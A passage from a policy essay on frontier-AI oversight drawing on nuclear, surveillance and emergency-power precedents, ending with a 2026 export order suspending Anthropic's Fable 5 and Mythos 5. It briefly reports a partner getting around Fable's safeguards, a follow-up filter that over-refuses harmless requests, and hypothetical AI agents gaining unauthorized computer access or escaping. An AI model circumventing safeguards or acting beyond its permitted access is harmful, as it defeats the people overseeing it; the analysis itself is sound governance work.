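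The case shows how much harm an official can do with a power that sounds purely protective. The government didn't have to convict Oppenheimer of a crime, and it could have stopped consulting him by letting his contract lapse. The hearing humiliated him and showed other scientists that they could be punished for giving unwelcome advice. In 2022, 55 years after his death, the Energy Secretary voided the decision because the process had been unfair.

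The secrecy rules also remained in force after the commission ended. In 1979, the government got a court order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. A journalist had compiled the article from public sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after another publication printed similar information.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call the Atomic Energy Act a reasonable precedent for letting officials classify dangerous AI research. They warn that courts would presume such a scheme unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They also note that only states are known to have acquired nuclear weapons. The difficulty of producing the explosive material may explain this as much as secrecy does, and someone who reads about a better way to train an AI model doesn't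 need any such material to try it.

### The promoter as regulator

The 1946 act made reactors a government monopoly. In 1954, Congress let private companies own them under licence, and told the AEC to encourage the new industry and keep it safe. Two years later, a company asked to build an experimental reactor near Detroit. The AEC's safety advisers concluded that they had too little information to be confident it would be safe there. The AEC withheld their report from the public and issued the permit. Unions sued, but the Supreme Court sided with the AEC in 1961. In 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and part of the reactor's fuel melted, though no dangerous amount of radiation escaped.

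In 1971, small-scale tests raised doubts about the emergency cooling systems in ordinary reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission held long hearings, which revealed that some of its own experts shared those doubts and had struggled to be heard inside the agency. By then, few people trusted the commission to judge the industry it promoted.

Congress had made this worse by giving one joint committee control over nearly all atomic legislation. Its members could see secrets that other legislators couldn't, and most were enthusiastic about nuclear power. In 1974, Congress split the AEC, giving safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and weapons to another agency.

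The FRONTIER Act would repeat part of this arrangement, because the Commerce Department exists largely to promote American business. A Secretary of Commerce who had recently helped a company win customers abroad might find it awkward to suspend that company's main product.

### Which problems anyone foresaw

The scientists of 1945 foresaw military influence and harmful secrecy, partly because they had already experienced both in their years under Groves. They would also have readily believed that officials might misuse security checks. But few seem to have expected a civilian commission to use those checks against Oppenheimer, their most famous leader, who had been willing to accept the army's bill.

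The conflict between promotion and safety was nearly impossible to foresee in 1946, because there was no private nuclear industry to regulate. Congress created the conflict in 1954, when it changed the commission's job. Better drafting in 1946 might have narrowed the secrecy rules, but it couldn't have prevented a conflict that came from a later law.

### Did the NRC block nuclear power?

Since the split, critics have made the opposite complaint, that the NRC made a useful technology too expensive to build because it had a duty to prevent accidents but no duty to ensure that people got electricity. Its record looks bad at first sight. It approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent over $500 million and two million hours of work preparing one design for approval.

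Having fewer reactors can also cause deaths. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha (2022) estimated that Germany's decision to close reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, because of air pollution from the fossil fuels burned instead. Air pollution must also have killed people in America wherever utilities burned coal in place of reactors that were never built.

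But the timing doesn't fit the simplest version of the complaint. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) compared the construction costs of reactors in seven countries, excluding interest. They found that costs nearly tripled among American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC didn't exist when work on those reactors began. Regulation may still have been partly to blame, because the AEC was tightening its rules in those years, but the AEC also wanted more reactors.

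Utilities had also stopped wanting new reactors, because growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after the 1973 oil shock and high interest rates made ten-year projects expensive to finance. They eventually cancelled every American reactor ordered between 1974 and 1978. They cancelled coal plants too, which the NRC didn't regulate.

Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) looked for the causes of rising costs in the accounts of American nuclear plants. "Soft" costs such as supervising workers explained more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules explained only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings. These causes are hard to separate completely, because a rule that changes halfway through construction can leave hundreds of workers waiting for new drawings, which the accounts will show as low productivity.

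More recent experience also suggests that getting permission was not the main obstacle. By 2018 the NRC had licensed 14 new reactors, but companies finished only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Those two were finished about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. An NRC rule about aircraft crashes had forced a redesign, but the builders also started with incomplete plans, and their main contractor went bankrupt. NuScale got NRC approval in January 2023 but lost its first customers that November because the expected price of the electricity had risen too far.

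South Korea built reactors at falling cost over several decades while keeping a safety regulator, so oversight doesn't have to make a technology unaffordable. Korean companies repeated a few standard designs, whereas American utilities often ordered custom ones. The NRC probably made reactors more expensive and discouraged new designs, but other factors also contributed a lot. In 2024, Congress told the NRC to stop limiting the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily, in effect admitting that the 1974 correction that created the agency went somewhat too far.

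### Why the Baruch Plan failed

A commission in Washington couldn't stop other countries from building a bomb. In early 1946, Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired a committee on international control. Consultants led by David Lilienthal, soon to be the AEC's first chairman, did most of the committee's work, and Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report concluded that inspection alone would fail. If countries ran their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to work out what each government meant to do with the output. The report instead proposed an international authority that would own the mines and the dangerous plants. Inspectors could then treat any other enrichment plant as a violation without proving its purpose. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so a government that seized the ones on its soil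 would alarm the others and still need about a year to make weapons.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations (UN) in June 1946. He added punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, then discuss inspection.

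Each government wanted the other to take the riskier step first. Under Baruch's plan, foreigners would survey Soviet mines and factories while the Americans still had bombs, and a UN majority friendly to Washington would decide on any punishment. Under Gromyko's, the United States would destroy its bombs with no means of checking whether the Soviets were building any. In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to block the plan.

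Historians still argue about whether Baruch's changes mattered. Stalin already had a large bomb program and might well have refused any version of the plan. He could do so because he didn't need anything the Americans were offering. Groves thought the Soviets might need twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he believed they lacked good uranium ore, but they tested one in August 1949.

### Inspection in return for technology

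President Eisenhower proposed a less ambitious bargain in 1953, which led to the opening of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. Countries could get help with civilian nuclear power if they let inspectors check that they weren't making weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, went further by requiring members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. In return, they gained access to civilian technology and a promise that the five recognized nuclear powers would work toward disarmament. They also gained some assurance that their neighbors weren't building weapons, which probably mattered more to many of them than reactors.

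The inspectors mostly do bookkeeping. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships out 45. It should have 105 left. If the inspectors find only 97, 8 kilograms are missing, which is the amount the IAEA assumes a country would need for one bomb. Seals and cameras help show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

This works only for material the inspectors know about. In 1991, after the Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons program partly at a site they visited regularly, in buildings they had no right to enter. The IAEA has since written a stronger agreement that gives its inspectors wider access, but countries can decline to sign it. If the agency finds a violation, it can report the country to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

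Countries could also refuse the whole bargain. India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without ever joining the treaty. North Korea joined and later announced its withdrawal. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

This was part of a wider pattern. Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programs, though it is hard to rule out that some sought the help because they already wanted a bomb. Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reported in 2016 that joining the treaty made countries less likely to pursue weapons, even after allowing for the fact that countries less interested in weapons join more readily. The bargain therefore seems to have worked overall, but it also spread the knowledge it was supposed to control.

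### The AI agency proposals of autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders published a statement asking UN members to "explore creating an international institution" for frontier AI. They want this institution to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. Representative Ro Khanna has also called for an agency on the nuclear model.

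Several other appeals followed. The table's information on the scientists' letter comes from Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), on the Paris commitments from Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and on the UN Secretary-General's request from Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*.

| Proposal | Backers | What they want |
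| --- | --- | --- |
| September call | 22 leaders at first | An institution for standards, verification and emergency meetings |
| Scientists' letter, 13 October | About 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | A body that sets containment standards and keeps a registry of incidents |
| Paris call, 9 November | Governments and seven companies at first, including OpenAI and Anthropic | Independent evaluations and ways to interrupt models |
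| Bridgetown summit, November | António Guterres, whose term ends in December | A risk framework with independent oversight, within a year |

None of these creates an authority. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the September call doesn't specify the thresholds. The announcement of the Paris call gave no timetable or penalties. Vague texts are easier to sign. According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would personally prefer an IAEA-like body inside the UN, but wants to keep the options open so that nobody rejects it merely because of the UN connection. A government that signs such a text has agreed only to discuss oversight, and may well refuse inspectors later.

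### What countries would get for accepting inspection

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency that would check how each country regulates its frontier developers. Only countries that passed could import the advanced chips needed to train the largest models. Over time, auditors could also send coded challenges to random chips in a data center. If a chip didn't respond promptly, it might be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditors would learn this without seeing what it was computing.

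Belfield argues that chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each of the sensitive nuclear goods he looked at has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. Training also needs enormous data centers, which are hard to hide. He acknowledges that the plan becomes much less attractive if developers learn to train dangerous models with far less computing power or to spread the work over many sites.

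Access to customers is another possible incentive. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to let AI companies into their combined markets only if the companies accept safety tests and audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron suggested something similar for the principles of the Paris call, in a video message quoted in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Such a condition could work without American or Chinese consent, as the EU's AI Act does now, but like the Act, it would be weak at overseeing models that companies are still testing.

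In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former chief of staff at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses examples from outside nuclear history. One is the Financial Action Task Force, which governments set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no inspectors with legal powers, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Banks elsewhere become reluctant to deal with those countries, so even governments that resent the lists often change their laws.

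### Who could refuse

The IAEA mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, but an AI agency would have to inspect the countries that have frontier models. Most leaders who signed the September call govern countries with no frontier developer, so they would give up little and gain some protection. The United States and China, which Guterres says hold most of the capacity to turn AI into a weapon, did not sign, and neither did Britain or France.

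President Trump said in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI and won't allow it (Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*). China says it wants the UN to have a central role (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Beijing risks little by saying this as long as Washington blocks the idea, so nobody yet knows whether China would let foreign inspectors into one of its data centers.

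An offer of chips wouldn't persuade the United States to consent, because American companies design the best ones. It might persuade China, but Washington is restricting China's access instead. On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced licensing rules meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in data centers abroad (Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). Days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few of the chips it may still buy, as it tries to develop its own, and that it is "probably many years behind". He may be right, but Groves was at least as confident that a shortage of uranium would hold back the Soviet Union, and he was wrong.

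### Where the comparison with atomic energy fails

Inspectors can detect stolen plutonium by checking how much is left, but copying a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, leaves the original in place, so an inventory wouldn't reveal the theft. Running a stolen model also takes much less computing power than training it did. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, after which no agency could get them back. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy thinks an AI version of the IAEA is unlikely for a similar reason, that the technology's spread is so hard to control (Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026)).

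Chips are the closest equivalent in AI to uranium ore, but better methods keep getting more capability out of the same chips, while the amount of explosive material in a ton of uranium stays the same. Inspectors who tracked only the largest data centers would therefore miss more of the capable systems each year unless the agency kept lowering its size threshold.

Private ownership is a smaller obstacle to inspection than it looks, since the inspectors who enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention regularly visit commercial chemical plants. Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run that inspectorate, is among those now arguing from such precedents. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) write that the world has governed global dangers before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. But Congress limited the chemical inspections when it wrote the treaty into American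 law in 1998. The President can refuse a surprise inspection on national security grounds, and inspectors can't take samples out of the country for analysis. AI companies guard their training methods at least as closely as chemical companies guard their formulas, and would surely ask for similar exceptions.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents, neither of which involves inspection. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement left open which incidents would count, what each side would disclose and when the channel would start working. By 10 November, Bessent had promised that the two countries would also exchange good practice in testing advanced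 models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)).

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in major military actions that use AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government gave up anything it would obviously have wanted to keep, and neither can check whether the other complies. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no breakthrough. The leaders plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

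The 1986 convention on reporting nuclear accidents is a better precedent for the incident channel than the Baruch Plan. In April of that year, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident until after detectors in Sweden had picked up the radiation. By September, governments had negotiated the convention, which runs through the IAEA and obliges them to notify others of accidents whose radiation could cross a border. The Soviet Union signed it. Giving a warning demands much less of a government than admitting inspectors, and every country might one day need a warning because it is downwind of an accident.

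However, a government can only pass on what it knows. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to require their own major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal law, though the FRONTIER Act would create one. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other. Triolo suggests cases in which an AI agent gains unauthorized access to computers in either country, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's threshold, the Hugging Face breach might not have led to a call. Sweden found out about Chernobyl on its own because radiation is easy to detect and trace, but a Chinese hospital whose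 network failed might not be able to tell whether the cause was an escaped American model, a criminal or its own software.

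## How granted powers come to be used for other purposes

Purpose drift is the use of a power for purposes that the people who granted it did not have in mind. For example, Atomic Energy Commission staff used secrecy rules to avoid lawsuits. Purpose drift usually happens in steps that seem reasonable to the people taking them.

In February 2008, officials in the English town of Poole secretly watched a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived close enough to a popular school. The officials relied on the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, which most people associated with terrorism and serious crime. But its broad wording let councils watch people to prevent or detect any crime. The council had a new problem, parents who lied about their address, and using an existing power was much quicker than asking Parliament for another. The family couldn't challenge surveillance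 they didn't know about. Other councils were using the act against litter and dog fouling, so each council had examples to follow. In 2010, a tribunal ruled that Poole had acted unlawfully.

Drift can also be harmless. Fire brigades rescue people from floods, and voters would surely have agreed to that if asked. Drift undermines consent when the people who granted the power would have refused the new use. Officials who want the new use are badly placed to judge whether those people would have refused it.

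### Section 215 and the phone records

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The House had passed it by 357 to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1. Section 215 of the act rewrote a 1998 law that let the FBI get records about suspected foreign agents from hotels, car-rental firms, storage companies and transport carriers. The FBI could now demand "any tangible things" from anyone, and the records no longer had to concern a suspect. The FBI still needed an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and normally hears only the government's side.

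Critics worried mostly that the FBI would look at what people borrowed from libraries. In response, Congress tried to tighten the law in March 2006 by requiring reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant" to an authorized investigation.

The National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in October 2001 on the President's authority alone. After newspapers began to expose the wider surveillance program in December 2005, officials looked for a law that would give the collection a firmer basis. In May 2006, they persuaded the court that all the call records of certain phone companies were relevant to terrorism investigations, arguing that analysts needed the whole collection to find unknown connections within it. No judge wrote an opinion explaining this reading of the law until 2013.

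The companies handed over the numbers, times and lengths of calls every day, but not what people said. An analyst could start from a suspicious number and follow its contacts for three steps. If each person has 75 contacts and none of them overlap, the first step reaches 75 numbers, the second 5,625 and the third 421,875. One search could therefore expose the calling records of as many people as live in a medium-sized city.

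The secret court did catch some violations. In 2009, it learned that the NSA had been comparing new records with a watch list of nearly 18,000 numbers, only about a tenth of which met the required standard of suspicion. It restricted the program for several months, but the public wasn't told. Some members of Congress also knew about the program. Senator Ron Wyden warned in May 2011 that Americans would be angry when they found out how the government had interpreted the law, but he couldn't legally tell them what he meant. Congress renewed section 215 that month. The House Intelligence Committee hadn't passed the administration's classified description of the program on to other House members, so many of them probably didn't know what they were renewing.

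On 5 June 2013, *The Guardian* published one of the court's orders, which NSA contractor Edward Snowden had copied. Representative Jim Sensenbrenner, who had introduced the PATRIOT Act in the House, said the program went far beyond what he had intended.

In January 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, concluded by three votes to two that section 215 didn't authorize the program. The majority reasoned that the records had no link to any particular investigation when the government collected them, and that the law allowed the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records. The board also found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. The two dissenters, both former Justice Department lawyers, thought the government's reading of the law was reasonable and the program might still prove useful.

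In May 2015, a federal appeals court in New York also ruled that the program had no basis in section 215. The government argued that Congress had approved its interpretation by renewing the law. The judges replied that Congress could hardly have approved one that many of its members, and the public, had never heard of. This is a sensible rule for consent in general, since people who renew a power haven't agreed to uses that officials hid from them.

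President Obama signed the USA Freedom Act on 2 June 2015, a day after section 215 briefly expired. The act ended bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies, but the government could ask the companies for a specific suspect's contacts. That system cost about $100 million over four years and twice gave the FBI information it didn't already have. The NSA shut it down in 2019 after repeatedly receiving records it had no right to. Section 215 lapsed again in March 2020 because the House and Senate couldn't agree on a renewal, although officials could still use it in investigations that had already begun.

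Bulk collection under section 215 lasted nine years, and the public didn't know about it for the first seven. The courts and Congress eventually corrected it, but only after a contractor disclosed the program, which prosecutors considered a serious crime.

### Tariffs under an emergency law

The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 let the President control financial dealings in wartime. In March 1933, with the country at peace, Franklin Roosevelt used it to close every bank, and Congress approved this a few days later. Richard Nixon put a 10% surcharge on imports in 1971, and government lawyers defended it in court under the same act. An appeals court accepted their argument in 1975.

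By 1977, Congress was unhappy with how presidents had used the Trading with the Enemy Act. It confined that act to wartime and passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) for "unusual and extraordinary" threats from abroad. But it copied much of the old wording, including a power to "regulate" imports. For almost fifty years, presidents used IEEPA mainly to freeze foreign assets and impose sanctions.

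In February 2025, President Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, citing drugs and migration. In April he extended tariffs to nearly every country, citing trade deficits, which the United States had run since the 1970s. Two lower courts ruled against him in May and an appeals court did in August, but the tariffs stayed in place during the appeals. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA doesn't authorize tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a power to regulate imports doesn't include a power to tax them, and that no earlier president had claimed otherwise.

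Justice Brett Kavanaugh's dissent relied partly on Nixon's surcharge. Congress reused the wording two years after a court read it to permit that surcharge, so it had arguably accepted the court's reading. His argument shows how using a power outside its original purpose can later become evidence of what the law means. The argument lost, but three justices agreed with it.

Importers had paid well over $100 billion by then. The tariffs were public from the first day, and businesses sued within weeks, so the final ruling took about a year instead of nine. Within hours of losing, Trump announced a new tariff under a weaker power, a 1974 trade law that no president had used in this way. That law limits such tariffs to 15% and to 150 days unless Congress extends them.

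### Higgs's ratchet and the powers that went back

The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that crises enlarge government permanently. Officials take on new powers during a war or depression. Some of these end afterwards, but government stays larger than it would have been without the crisis, because agencies and their beneficiaries want to keep what they have, courts have approved the new powers, and people have got used to them. Higgs cared more about what officials are allowed to do than about how much they spend. In one of his better examples, Roosevelt used a wartime act against a banking panic.

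Governments have given back many emergency powers. The US government took over the railways in 1917 and returned them in 1920. After the Second World War, it ended nearly all rationing and price controls within about two years. Federal spending rose from around 10% of the American economy in 1940 to more than 40% in 1944, then fell to about 11% by 1948. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939, mainly for conscription and rationing, but by 1950 the police were routinely demanding them. In 1951, judges upheld the conviction of Clarence Willcock, a motorist who had refused to show his card, but the Lord Chief Justice criticized the police for using a wartime law in this way. The government scrapped the cards the next year.

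Higgs could answer that he always expected a partial retreat, and Congress did return the railways with heavier regulation than before. But expecting only a partial retreat makes his claim hard to test, because almost any power that remains counts in its favor. Government also grew a great deal in Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars, so some of the growth he attributed to crises would probably have happened anyway. His explanation of why some powers survive is more convincing than his use of "permanently", which is too strong for particular powers.

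Most of the powers that governments gave back had annoyed many people every day. Every household noticed sugar rationing, but hardly anyone in 1925 noticed that the President still had powers under the 1917 act. People would immediately notice an order to switch off a popular AI model, and the companies affected would have good lawyers. A power to demand information, which seems the mildest an oversight authority could have, is more like section 215. AI developers hold an enormous number of private conversations. Anthropic, for instance, keeps data from customers of its Fable 5 model for 30 days to investigate misuse. If an authority could demand any records "relevant" to a safety investigation, a later official might ask for those conversations to find tax evaders or leakers, and the users might never know.

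### What the 2018 export law was for

Export controls restrict the sale abroad of goods and knowledge with military uses. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran these controls, lists night-vision equipment, communications satellites, encryption and semiconductors among the subjects of past disputes over them. The main export statute lapsed in 2001, and for 17 years presidents kept the rules in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Congress gave the rules a permanent basis in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which also required the government to identify emerging technologies essential to national security. Congress added this requirement largely because members feared that Chinese companies were acquiring such technologies before any rule applied.

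The Commerce Department can publish a new export control as a regulation, or it can send a company a private "is informed" letter. The letter tells the company that it needs a licence for a certain export, effective immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from particular customers in China, often before it published a broader rule. Acting quickly and privately makes sense in those cases, because buyers who saw a restriction coming would stock up.

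### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent the company an "is informed" letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person could have access to either version, even an Anthropic employee in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both versions off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order didn't cover.

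The government's security case came mostly from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Sacks said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks compared the result to a cyber weapon. If he was right, waiting for public comment would have given hostile hackers a few weeks to use it. Anthropic itself had considered Mythos-level skills dangerous enough to restrict, so officials had some reason to worry.

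Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen evidence only of a narrow trick that revealed a few minor software flaws. It tested the trick further over the next two weeks and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working attack. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, but the results are specific enough for outsiders to check, and the government hasn't published any that contradict them. The danger from this trick therefore seems to have been small, although officials may not have known that on 12 June.

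### Was access an export?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The 2018 act allows interim controls on emerging technology, and a regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither ground fits easily. Anthropic's customers use the model over the internet and never receive a copy, and Mayer Brown points out that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software isn't an export. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power. The military-intelligence rule concerns certain countries, but the letter also applied to Canadians.

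The department's best argument is probably distillation, in which a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Distillation does take something valuable out of the country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that export rules already deal with a similar case. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet showing the finished program to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export.

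The 2018 act also describes a process for identifying emerging technologies, in which several departments take part and the public can comment. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had preceded the letter and none was required. He may be right about "is informed" letters in general, but it is less clear that the department can skip the process and still rely on the part of the act that depends on it.

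How the dispute ended is the best evidence of drift. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos again. Anthropic trained an additional filter that blocks the reported trick more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests, and on 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both versions. Foreigners got their access back because the product had become safer. A law about who may receive American technology had been used for 18 days to regulate product safety, ten days after the White House expressly rejected mandatory licensing.

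Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on security for future models. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that the department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments. Kessler told the committee that other developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary review process. Those developers will probably feel less free to decline the review.

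No court ruled on any of it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The public can read the letter only because Bloomberg obtained it. The government doesn't appear to have published its technical assessment or explained which military-intelligence use it feared. Such letters are private, so nobody outside the government can be sure whether other AI companies have received one.

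In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had asked Congress for such a power only days before, so the company didn't adopt this position in response to the order.

### Drift, capture and targeting

Many people suspected that the order had more to do with Anthropic than with Fable. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon could have stopped buying from Anthropic without this designation, which also stops other contractors from using its models in defense work.

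Hegseth relied on two laws, and courts have ruled differently on each. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California threw out the designation under one law, which requires a risk of sabotage by an adversary. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it, and the majority decided that training a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying the question is "what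 Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover a contractor's honest and open enforcement of its restrictions. Anthropic has challenged the ruling.

Congress passed that law in December 2018, after scares about the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the ruling may turn a tool associated with hostile suppliers into one used against domestic companies. This would be purpose drift even if the majority read the law correctly, because courts mostly enforce a law's text, which can allow uses that legislators didn't have in mind.

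Political targeting is a different fault from drift. A tax inspector who audits only the governor's critics is using her power for its normal purpose, collecting tax, and may find real fraud, but she is wrong to choose whom to audit in this way. Drift can be detected by comparing a power's use with its original purpose, but detecting targeting requires comparing how officials treat similar cases. The phone records program was a clear case of drift without targeting, since it collected nearly everyone's records. Judge Lin found good evidence of targeting in the Pentagon's case.

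The evidence of targeting is weaker for the June order. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable skills, and that Hegseth celebrated the order on social media. But Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the White House asked OpenAI later that month to limit its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners. The government may have ordered Anthropic but only asked OpenAI because of favoritism, or because Anthropic had earlier refused to withdraw the model. Officials who wanted to ruin Anthropic would also probably not have given the models back within three weeks. Hostility may have made officials more willing to sign the order without being their reason for it.

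Regulatory capture explains even less. The complaint reportedly came from Amazon, and a regulator that served the industry might well act on one company's complaint about another. But Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, so it probably lost money because of the shutdown.

These distinctions matter when Congress drafts a new law, because narrower wording can prevent drift but does little to stop an official from applying a clear rule only to his enemies.

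### Would it be safer to have no AI authority?

In The Blaze's *Bern notice*, Justin Haskins argues against the new federal regulatory department that Sanders and Casar want. He fears that officials would use it to favor well-connected companies or advance their own causes. If an industry captures one state's regulator, people in other states are still protected, but a captured federal regulator would affect the whole country.

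All of this could happen, but the United States had no AI authority in June 2026, and the government still removed a model from the market worldwide in one evening. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that a licensing regime had arrived, though "not the one anyone asked for". Just Security argued that without broader AI safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no option except private, one-off orders.

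When the government relies on an old law that fits badly, courts have a reason to intervene. They struck down the tariffs because IEEPA was about something else, and an order under a law written for AI would be much harder to overturn. Someone who expects officials to abuse any power they get could therefore reasonably prefer that they keep using badly fitting laws and losing in court. However, this only works if the dispute lasts long enough for a court to decide it. The government withdrew the June order after 18 days but kept the commitments Anthropic had made, and the order still served as a warning to everybody else.

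A dedicated authority wouldn't automatically end the use of older laws either. The FRONTIER Act's limits apply to orders based on imminent catastrophic risk. In June, Lutnick cited a different risk, that foreign military intelligence would get the model, so he could probably have sent the same letter with the act in force. To prevent that, Congress would have to restrict the export-control power as well. But the country would still need that power to stop a developer from selling a model's weights to a hostile army, so Congress has good reason to hesitate.

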